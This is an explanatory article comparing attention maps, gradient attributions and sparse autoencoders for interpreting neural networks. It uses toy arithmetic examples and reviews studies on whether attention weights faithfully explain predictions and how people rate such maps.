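# Comparing attention maps, gradient attributions and sparse autoencoders by human judgement

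## The three methods and what "understanding a feature" means for each

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. The network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers, and nobody can tell why it gave a particular output just by reading the arithmetic. Researchers have therefore built methods that convert part of the arithmetic into something a person can look at, such as a sentence with some words coloured in, a photograph with bright patches laid over it, or a list of text passages that have something in common. To find out which of these displays help, researchers often ask participants to rate the output of two or more methods or use it to answer test questions, then rank the methods by the results.

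An attention map shows the weights a model's attention mechanism uses to mix information from different input positions. A gradient attribution scores each input element using the derivative of a chosen model output with respect to that element. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rebuilds the model's internal activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary, and people then study the entries one by one. Ranking the three methods makes sense only if they explain the same thing, and it is far from obvious that they do.

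The sentence "The film was not good" is enough to show how the three methods differ. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives it a score, above zero for praise and below zero for criticism. All the numbers in this example are invented and small enough to check by hand.

### Attention: how one position draws on the others

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the network design on which most language models still rest. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text, and each of its layers updates those vectors. Part of the update is attention:

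$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For every position, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector by multiplying the current vector by learned matrices. These vectors form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which measures how well the two match. Each product is divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep the products of long vectors from growing so large that training slows down. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each resulting score and divides by the total for the row, so the weights in a row are positive and add up to one.

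Suppose one attention head (a layer runs several copies of this mechanism in parallel) updates the vector for "good", with $d_k = 4$. The query of "good" has a dot product of 0 with the key of "The", 2 with "film", 0 with "was", 4 with "not" and 2 with its own key. Dividing these by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$ gives 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1, which the softmax converts to weights of 0.07, 0.18, 0.07, 0.50 and 0.18. These weights form one row of an attention map. On a coloured display "not" is the brightest word, and most readers will find that sensible, since a classifier has to combine "not" with "good" somehow.

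The weights are only half of the sum, though. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head as

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x_j)=(x_jW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that enters the head at position $j$, $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $y_i$ is the output for position $i$. The matrix $W^V$ and the bias $b^V$ produce the value vector, and $W^O$ maps it back to the width the rest of the model uses. Let the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ be (0.3, 0) for "The", (0, 1) for "film", (0, 0.3) for "was", (−0.2, 0) for "not" and (2, 0) for "good". Weighting and adding them gives (0.28, 0.20). The part that comes from "not" has length 0.10 and the part that comes from "good" has length 0.36, so the brightest word on the map supplies less than a third as much as a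 word with a much smaller weight.

The same thing happens in real models. In BERT, an early transformer, the separator token that marks the end of a passage receives very large attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's transformed vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so a head that puts most of its weight on the token gets almost nothing from it.

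Two other limits follow from the formula. The version of BERT in that experiment has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the five-word example would produce 144 maps of 25 weights each, and whoever prepares the display has to choose among them or average them. The formula also has no term for the output, so a classifier with separate scores for praise and criticism would have the same maps for both. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, because many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of a sentence, but researchers went on to have a long dispute about whether the weights explain a prediction.

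### Gradients: how the output responds to each word

Gradient attribution begins with the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the task this way: a network takes an input $x=[x_1,\dots,x_N]$ and produces outputs $S_1,\dots,S_C$; someone picks one output $S_c$, and the method assigns to every $x_i$ a value $R_i^c$ for its contribution to that output. The two simplest choices are the plain gradient and gradient × input:

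$$R_i^c=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_i^c=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) credits the plain gradient to Simonyan and colleagues and its product with the input to Shrikumar and colleagues.

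A real classifier represents each word by hundreds of numbers, and someone has to boil the derivatives down to one score per word. For the example a single number per word will do: 0.1 for "The", 0.5 for "film", 0.2 for "was", 1 for "not" and 2 for "good". A formula short enough to differentiate by hand can stand in for the classifier:

$$S=0.8\,x_{\text{The}}+0.2\,x_{\text{film}}+x_{\text{good}}-1.5\,x_{\text{not}}\,x_{\text{good}}$$

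The score is −0.82, which indicates criticism. The derivative is 0.8 for "The", 0.2 for "film", 0 for "was" and −3.0 for "not". For "good" it is $1-1.5\times 1=-0.5$. This value is negative even though "good" is a word of praise, because "not" multiplies it in this sentence and a stronger "good" would push the score further down. A participant who sees "good" in the colour for criticism may conclude that the classifier is wrong about the word, even though the display is correct for this input.

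Multiplying by the input gives 0.08, 0.10, 0, −3.0 and −1.0. The plain gradient ranks "The" above "good" in size (0.8 against 0.5), while gradient × input ranks "good" far above "The". Neither ranking is a mistake. Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model of someone's capital in ten years, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. A person deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. If the person has already put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, and wants to know where the final 115,000 came from, they should compare the products, 105,000 and 10,000, which rank the first investment higher.

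Accounts differ on why the derivative should be multiplied by the input. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) treats the input as a model-independent filter that may make the map less noisy. For Ancona and colleagues, the derivative describes the effect of tiny changes around the actual input, while the product estimates how an element's presence affected the output. This estimate is exact only in a linear model. In the film example, the products add up to −3.82 although the score is −0.82, because the term that multiplies "not" by "good" is counted twice. Integrated gradients correct the total by averaging the derivative along a path from a blank input to the real one.

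### Sparse autoencoders: which recurring pattern is active

Attention maps and gradient attributions both assign numbers to words, which people can already read. A sparse autoencoder works with the activations inside the network, which are less familiar. A single neuron, one number in an activation vector, is often hard to interpret by collecting the texts that make it large, because those texts can be unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

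*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied one possible cause. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Most properties are also absent from most texts, so two rarely occur together. A network can therefore use superposition, in which it represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each its own direction, with some interference when two occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial properties in two dimensions. When all the properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored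 all five in a pentagon.

They also warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small counterexample. It has one neuron that can only be on or off, and four properties that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next word. The prediction loss that training tries to reduce is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one property and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition, such as when properties lie at right angles to each other but along directions that don't line up with the neurons.

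In either case it makes sense to look for directions instead of neurons, and superposition is the reason to allow more directions than there are neurons. In the standard form, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out in full, an SAE has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d,\qquad L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

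Here $h$ is an activation vector of length $d$ from one layer of the network, which stays frozen throughout. The encoder matrix $W_e$ and bias $b_e$ turn it into a code $z$ of length $m$, with $m$ larger than $d$. ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder matrix $W_d$ and bias $b_d$ build the reconstruction $\hat h$ out of the code, and the columns of $W_d$ are the directions that make up the dictionary. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values in the code times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. A large $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. (Later variants change the ReLU or the penalty.)

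In the film example, suppose the classifier has two neurons and its activation vector at the position of "good" is $h=(1.2,\ 1.7)$. The dictionary has three entries, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The dot products of $h$ with the three directions are 2.08, −0.06 and −1.20. With an encoder bias of −0.08 for every entry and no decoder bias, the code is $z=(2,\ 0,\ 0)$, so only the first entry is active. The reconstruction is (1.2, 1.6) and the squared error is 0.01. With $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty adds 0.02, for a loss of 0.03.

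Researchers can't tell from the value 2 what the first entry stands for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists two ways to find out. Researchers can collect the inputs on which the entry is most active, or change the activation along its decoder direction and observe the effect on the output. Suppose the first entry is also active on "never worth the money" and "hardly a success", and a researcher labels it "negated praise". Suppose the second is active on cast lists. The first neuron's activation then rises for both negated praise and cast lists, because both directions have a positive first coordinate. Anyone who studied that neuron alone would find a mix of unrelated inputs.

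Cunningham and colleagues found a dictionary entry that is active almost exclusively on apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as would be expected if the entry helps to predict possessives and words like "let's". But it is inactive on many apostrophes, and two other entries cover the ones in phrases such as "we'll" and "don't". A person who saw only the strongest examples and labelled the entry "apostrophes" would have been partly wrong. Dictionaries are also large. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 entries, and concentrated on one dictionary with 4,096.

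### Two meanings of "feature"

The table below compares the invented results for the sentence. The last column gives the activation of the "negated praise" entry at each position.

| Word | Attention weight, row for "good" | Gradient | Gradient × input | SAE entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |
| film | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| was | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0.50 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
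| good | 0.18 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

These columns describe different things, although an experimenter could print any of them as a sentence with coloured words and participants would have trouble telling them apart. The attention column shows how one head in one layer mixes positions when it updates "good" for this input. One gradient column shows how the final score would change if a word's number changed a little, and the other shows roughly how much each word added to the score. The SAE column marks where the sentence contains a pattern that also occurs in many other texts. It gives no information about the score until somebody changes the entry and measures the effect.

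The literature uses the word "feature" in two senses. Ancona and colleagues use it for an element of the input, such as a pixel or a word, which we can call an input feature. In work on SAEs, it means a direction in activation space, which we can call a learned feature. Even the people who work with learned features have trouble defining them. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first is any function of the input, but this would count "cat plus car" as much as "cat". The second is a property that humans understand, which would exclude, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has discovered and nobody has yet recognised. The third, which they had in mind without being very attached to it, is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. *Position* (2025) has a more practical solution, and reserves "interpretable feature" for one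 whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept that someone can describe in words. Every entry in an SAE dictionary is a learned feature, but people have to check whether it is interpretable.

The meaning of "understanding a feature" depends on the kind of feature. For an input feature such as the word "not", which the person already knows, it means knowing what part the word played in the output. For a learned feature, the person must first find out what the feature is. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description of the inputs that activate it, then for an account of its effect on later layers that fits the description. They also want the whole dictionary of features to account for a good share of what the layer does. The phrase is harder to apply to attention maps, because a map relates positions to one another, and beyond the first layer the vector at the position of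 "good" already contains information from neighbouring positions.

A results table might have a column headed "feature understanding", in which gradient maps score 4.1 out of 5 and SAE entries score 3.2 (again invented). The participants who rated gradient maps judged whether they could see which familiar words mattered for one prediction, while those who rated SAE entries judged whether a set of passages had a theme they could name. The table doesn't show whether the gap of 0.9 comes from the methods or from the second task being harder. A different question could reverse the ranking, because a gradient map alone doesn't show which other sentences would set off the same internal response. Nor can a reader tell from an SAE entry's list of passages which word in a particular sentence the score depends on most.

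### Plausibility, faithfulness, simulatability

A vague question also leaves open which quality of an explanation people should judge. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that many papers conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses some information and will be wrong for some inputs.

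Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation is a made-up heat map over a text. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People trust the model more when the map looks sensible, which is exactly when the model is right, so they make better decisions with the map than without it. But the map doesn't show what the model used to reach its answer.

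The film sentence is an example of the reverse, a faithful explanation that looks wrong. The derivative of the score is larger for "The" than for "good", which few readers would believe of a sentiment classifier, but the stand-in formula is known in full and the derivative is exactly right. In a real but less clear-cut case, Ancona and colleagues compared two maps for a network that had classified a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit, which looks like a very reasonable clue. Occlusion, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and records the change in the output, gave a map that looked scattered. They then deleted pixels in the order each map gave. The first pixels from the occlusion map changed the output faster, but after about 20 deletions the integrated gradients map did better. The occlusion map was therefore more accurate about single pixels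 but less accurate about many pixels together. Ancona and colleagues worry that people who judge maps by eye favour whatever matches their expectations, at the expense of methods that may follow the network more closely.

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. If they are right, a ranking based on human ratings measures plausibility, however the rating scale is labelled.

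Simulatability is how well someone who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Testing this seems to avoid the need to rely on people's opinions of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg call the procedure forward simulation rather than simulatability, and credit it to Doshi-Velez and Kim. Participants see the input and the explanation, but have no access to the model, and predict what it will answer. When the explanation is a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers can count how often its outputs match the original model's. A heat map does not produce outputs, so a person has to use it to predict the model's answers.

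The random heat map would pass this test too. Suppose participants can tell whether a review is positive or negative, and have noticed that highlighted punctuation goes with the classifier's mistakes. They predict the correct label when content words are highlighted and the other label when commas and full stops are. With only two labels, they will be right every time, but they will have learned nothing about how the classifier processes a sentence. A high simulation score shows that participants received information about the outputs, which could have come from a faithful account of the model's computation or from a side channel like the punctuation.

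## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

An attention map takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to compute the weights anyway. By 2019, many papers on language models had printed these maps and cited the brightest words as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation* and rejected it, but other researchers soon objected to their tests. The dispute matters for any comparison that relies on human participants, because if the brightest words did not drive the prediction, the map has misled everyone who finds it convincing, and a high rating does not count in its favour.

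### The first tests

Most of Jain and Wallace's models read a text with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the words one at a time in both directions. It produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a last layer turns the sum into a prediction. Each word has only one weight, so there is no need to choose among heads or layers. Jain and Wallace trained these models on seven binary classification tasks, using texts that included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also covered question answering and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

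"Attention is not Explanation" argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient size, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. For negative sentences in SST, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, the mean τ was 0.40, so the rankings agreed on about 70% of pairs. For the full-length reviews in IMDb, it was 0.37. For newsgroup posts about baseball, which the model had to tell apart from posts about hockey, it was 0.08, hardly better than chance. Comparing attention with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is missing, gave similar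 results. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than with attention, except on the inference task.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to 0.69 on the SST sentences and 0.65 on the baseball posts. The LSTM's τ was probably lower because the hidden state it produces for a word such as "good" also contains information about the surrounding words. The attention weight on that state applies to "good" in its context, but the display highlights only the word itself.

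Jain and Wallace's other test changed the weights. In one review, which calls the film a waste of time, "waste" had the most weight and the output was 0.01, a nearly certain "negative". Shuffling the weights among the words changed this output by a median of only 0.006. They then used an optimiser to make the weights as different as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For this review, the new weights were highest on "was". They argued that if the original weights explain the prediction, so do the new ones, but "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words nearly determine the diagnosis and moving weight away from them did change the output.

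Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights rank the hidden states by their effect on the output, not whether they show which words mattered. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible answers. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and ran the last layer again. Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which supports attention as a ranking. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero, and for 84% to 90% of the documents neither removal changed the model's decision. This surprised them because the models' attention was spread over whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document.

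They then removed hidden states in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention often beat a random order, but in many cases it did much worse than a ranking by the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the derivative ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents. It has this advantage because the layer after the attention is linear apart from a final softmax, so the derivative measures how strongly each hidden state pushes towards the predicted answer, which the weight alone does not show. Ordinary gradient maps use derivatives with respect to the words, so this result does not support them.

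### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the search for alternative weights. Training fits the attention layer and the layers around it to each other, but Jain and Wallace had changed the weights independently of the layer that computes them. They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the optimiser could adjust 179 weights and had to keep only one output unchanged, and its success was to be expected. Nobody had shown a trained model that produces such weights by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

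Jain and Wallace had already conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substitute weights. They also acknowledged that one prediction may have several plausible explanations, although they thought the model should then highlight all of them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They trained versions that weighted every word equally and compared the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. The table shows their results alongside the agreement between attention weights and gradients that Jain and Wallace measured.

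| Dataset | τ between attention and gradient (class 0 / class 1) | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Agreement is lowest on the newsgroup posts, where learned weights hardly improved the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from their later tests because weights that a model doesn't need are a poor test of whether attention explains anything. But unneeded weights don't account for the low agreement elsewhere. Learned weights helped most on the diabetes task, and τ there is about the same as for AG News, where they made almost no difference.

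Next, they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. On SST the weights varied little. For patients without diabetes they varied a great deal, so the alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found there look less remarkable. This variation is still a problem for anyone who wants to show such a map to participants, because two copies that differ only in their starting values could produce quite different maps.

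In their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDb this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it had learned itself, and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights therefore pick out words that are useful for the task, and Wiegreffe and Pinter describe them as a measure of importance that does not depend on the model. But the weights are faithful only if they reflect how the LSTM itself used the words, and another network's scores can't show whether they do.

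Finally, they trained whole models to match the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. The training succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those found in the text-by-text search. When the simpler network used these new weights, its score fell to 0.700 on IMDb and from 0.824 to 0.592 on SST. On the anaemia task, it scored 0.932 with the new weights and 0.931 with the original ones, so the test gives no reason to prefer the original weights there.

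Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated this last experiment and were reluctant to conclude much from it. A model that has to copy another's predictions also has to copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar weights. If the weights still end up far apart, nobody can tell whether the new ones are misleading or just another good explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that even in models trained this way, the weights remained tied to the mutual information between the hidden states and the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

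Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted part of the original case against attention, but that part has since been criticized. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports an objection by Neely and colleagues that low agreement between two methods counts against one of them only if the other is nearly right. Neely and colleagues compared a range of attribution methods and found little correlation among them. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients as the truth. The objection does not apply to the removal tests, which measure the effect on the output directly. In those tests, attention was better than a random guess but unreliable. Wiegreffe and Pinter exposed gaps in the argument against attention, but they did not show that the weights are faithful.

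### How a large weight can mean little

Some of the ways attention weights mislead can be shown with arithmetic alone. Suppose two tokens have the same value vector, (1, 2). The output is (1, 2) whether their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, but the attention map highlights a different token in each case.

Different attention weights can give the same output even when the value vectors differ. With value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. An alternative set of weights has to satisfy one equation for each number in the value vector, and one more because the weights must add up to one. If there are more tokens than equations, there are infinitely many solutions. The value vectors in the 12-head version of BERT have 64 numbers, so every head has alternative weights with an identical output whenever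 the text is longer than 65 tokens. Brunner and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem and separated the part of the weights that affects the output from the part that doesn't. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, since the network computes its weights from queries and keys and may never produce the alternatives.

A word's contribution also depends on the length of its transformed vector, as with the short vector for "not" in the film example. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by that length. The product measures the size of the contribution but not its direction. If two words make contributions of length 0.4 in opposite directions, the contributions cancel out, but both words are still bright on the corrected map.

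An attention sink is a token, like BERT's separator, that receives a lot of weight but adds very little to the head's output. It still affects that output by taking weight away from other tokens. Suppose the separator has weight 0.8 and a value of 0, and "good" has weight 0.2 and a value of 5, so the head's output is 1. Without the separator, "good" would have all the weight and the output would be 5. A participant who sees a bright separator is unlikely to guess that it reduces the output in this way.

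### From one layer to a transformer

The 2019 tests mostly used classifiers with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network. There is reason to expect the same problem, or a worse one, in transformers, because they combine information from different words in every layer. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed well with gradients only when each vector was computed from a single word.

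Mixing between positions can reverse the ranking of words by attention weight. Suppose that in the second layer of a small transformer, the position of "good" gives weight 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to the position of "not". In the first layer, "good" gives 0.6 to "not" and 0.4 to itself, while "not" gives 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to "good". The second layer's map ranks "good" far above "not". But if we trace the weights back to the original words by multiplying along each path and adding the results, "not" gets 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 and "good" gets 0.37.

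Attention rollout (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) does this for all layers and also accounts for the transformer adding each position's old vector to its new one. It averages each layer's weights with a map on which each position attends only to itself. In the example, this changes the result to 0.33 for "not" and 0.67 for "good". The order flips again because the averaging gives the old and new vectors equal weight, which the model need not do. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, so the arithmetic about equal, short and opposing vectors applies to it too.

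Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived exactly how attention and gradients are related in a transformer with one layer. For a single head, the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to the vector $e_t$ of token $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\Big)W_k^{\top}q$$

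Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight, $v_t$ the value vector, $q$ the query of the token that the classifier reads, $d$ the length of the queries and keys, and $W_v$, $W_k$ and $W_\ell$ the matrices for the values, the keys and the final linear layer. The first term is the effect of changing what the token contributes. The second is the effect of changing how the weight is distributed, and it is zero when the token's value equals the weighted average. Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, which explains why attention and gradients correlate somewhat in such a small model. But both also contain $W_\ell$, which an attention map leaves out. If $W_\ell v_t=0$, the final layer discards the token's contribution, however large its attention weight.

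For that case, Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the token's influence disappears from LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. Their formula for LIME assumes a long text in which no token has a dominant share of the weight. A sink with 80% of the weight breaks that assumption, and removing it can change the output greatly, as the separator example shows. In one review they tested, "popular" ranked as the most important word by attention, whether they averaged over the heads or took the maximum, but not by LIME or any of the gradient methods.

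Wen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that learn to match brackets and found that a single layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the model remains highly accurate. Li and colleagues (2023) showed that a transformer can come close to the best possible loss on a topic-modelling task with all attention weights equal, because its other parts compensate. These theoretical results come from small models with artificial tasks or simplified training, but they rule out any general assumption that the weights contain the core of what a transformer has learned.

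Evidence from larger models is more limited than it looks. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) removed the top-ranked word from the input and counted how often the prediction changed, across five datasets and five encoders, including BERT. With the same kind of attention layer as Jain and Wallace's main models, ranking by attention changed 8.4% of predictions, ranking by the derivative with respect to the attention weights changed 8.2%, and ranking by the product of the two changed 11.7%. With dot-product attention, the figures were 5.4%, 6.9% and 8.2%. Attention did about as well as the derivative in the first setting and worse in the second, while the product changed the most predictions in both. But the weights tested were those of an extra attention layer added on top of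 BERT, so these results are weak evidence about the 144 heads inside it.

To make attention more faithful, they also proposed multiplying each weight by a learned score that depends on the word but not its context. On this test, the change raised the figure for the product to as much as 14.0% but lowered it for attention alone, for example from 8.4% to 7.3%, so the raw weights did not become a better guide to the most important word.

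*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) included two real transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. It examined whether the highlighted part of the input supports the prediction or works against it, which earlier tests had mostly ignored. Its faithfulness violation test removes the input feature with the largest score and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction implied by the score's sign. For example, the stand-in formula scores "The film was not good" at −0.82, and removing "film" lowers this to −0.92. A map that shows "film" as the strongest reason for a verdict of criticism would therefore fail, because the word weakens that verdict.

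Raw attention failed for 31% of texts from Yelp, 28% from AG News and 40% of the image questions. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its derivative, the failures dropped to 2%, 3% and 6%. They attributed most of the problem to the missing sign, since attention weights are never negative. Their figures suggest that the missing sign is only part of the problem, because using the derivative's size without its sign gave fewer failures (15%, 7% and 25%) than using its sign without its size (16%, 18% and 27%). Raw attention therefore seems to give weight to the wrong features as well as lacking a sign. Weighting by the length of the value vectors did not solve the problem, since lengths are never negative either. This method and raw attention did worst among the attention-based methods.

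One can object that the test judges attention weights on whether a word counted for or against the answer, which they don't indicate. A caption such as "bright words mattered, for or against the answer" would remove the false implication about direction, but it would also give participants less information for predicting the output. Removing part of an input also produces texts and images unlike any the model has seen, so Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing it. Nearly all the methods they tested failed more often on models with more layers. Multiplying attention by its derivative failed 14 percentage points more often on the transformers than on simpler models, though a variant made for transformers did better.

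Classification may also be an unusually hard case for attention. According to Chaszczewicz, Vashishth and colleagues argued that the early critics and defenders had all tested one type of task, and that attention explains more in others. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes tests that extended to pairs of texts, text generation and self-attention, the kind that transformers use. Whether attention explains a prediction may well depend on the task, so a result about attention maps from one kind of model or question may not hold for another.

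### People's ratings of attention maps

Readers can find a map sensible even when it fails these tests. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured both how sensible the maps seemed and how faithful they were, using the same model. Their LSTM with attention predicted how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", the feeling is positive and the word "respect" expresses it. Annotators had marked such words in the MPQA collection of texts. Zhong and colleagues trained one version of the model on the labels alone, and a second with an extra penalty that pushed its attention towards the marked words. They call the first version's attention "non-trained", although the model learned those weights too, without using the marked words.

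Crowd workers saw the attention maps of both versions for the same sentence. They judged whether each map was a sensible explanation and, if both were, which they preferred. In about 700 judgements, they called the maps trained on human markings sensible 93.3% of the time and the others 87.9%. They preferred the map trained on human markings in 34.7% of cases and the other in 18.0%; the rest were draws.

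To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. They then went down the list of words ranked by attention until they reached it. With the trained attention, this took 17 words on average, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the weight, compared with an expected 50% for a random map. The maps that people found sensible more than nine times out of ten were therefore worse than chance at identifying the word the model relied on most.

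The same training worked on another collection, where annotators had usually marked only one or two words per sentence. There, the number of words to check fell from 8.5 to 2.0 for correct predictions, and the weight above the decisive word fell from 78% to 10%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that training on the longer markings in MPQA led the model to attend to words it didn't need. The workers' high ratings on MPQA did not indicate the failure.

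The ratings are hard to interpret because the workers saw no maps with shuffled weights as a control. The 87.9% would mean far more if shuffled maps had scored 30% than if they had scored 80%. The workers also saw only sentences that both versions had classified correctly with a confidence above 0.5. The side-by-side preference is more informative, but it shows only that people like attention that resembles their own markings.

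Researchers sometimes build this preference into their definition of faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder describe attention as faithful when it puts most of its weight on words a human would consider relevant to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this plausibility, and on MPQA plausibility and faithfulness diverged. Developers can also train a model's attention to mislead people who read its maps, with little change in the model's accuracy.

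### Which attention map to put in a comparison

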